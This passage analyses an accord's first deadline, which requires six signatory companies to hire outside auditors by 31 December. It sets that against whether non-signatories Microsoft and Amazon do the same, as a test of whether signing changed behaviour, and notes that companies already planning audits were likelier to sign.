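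The accord's first deadline is a small test of whether signing changes behaviour. Each of the six signatories should have hired an outside auditor by 31 December, while Microsoft and Amazon have made no such promise under the accord. If Microsoft and Amazon also hire auditors at about the same time and give them similar access, the accord probably made little difference. If only the signatories hire auditors, the promise or the pressure behind it may have mattered, but companies that already planned to hire one would also have been more willing to sign.
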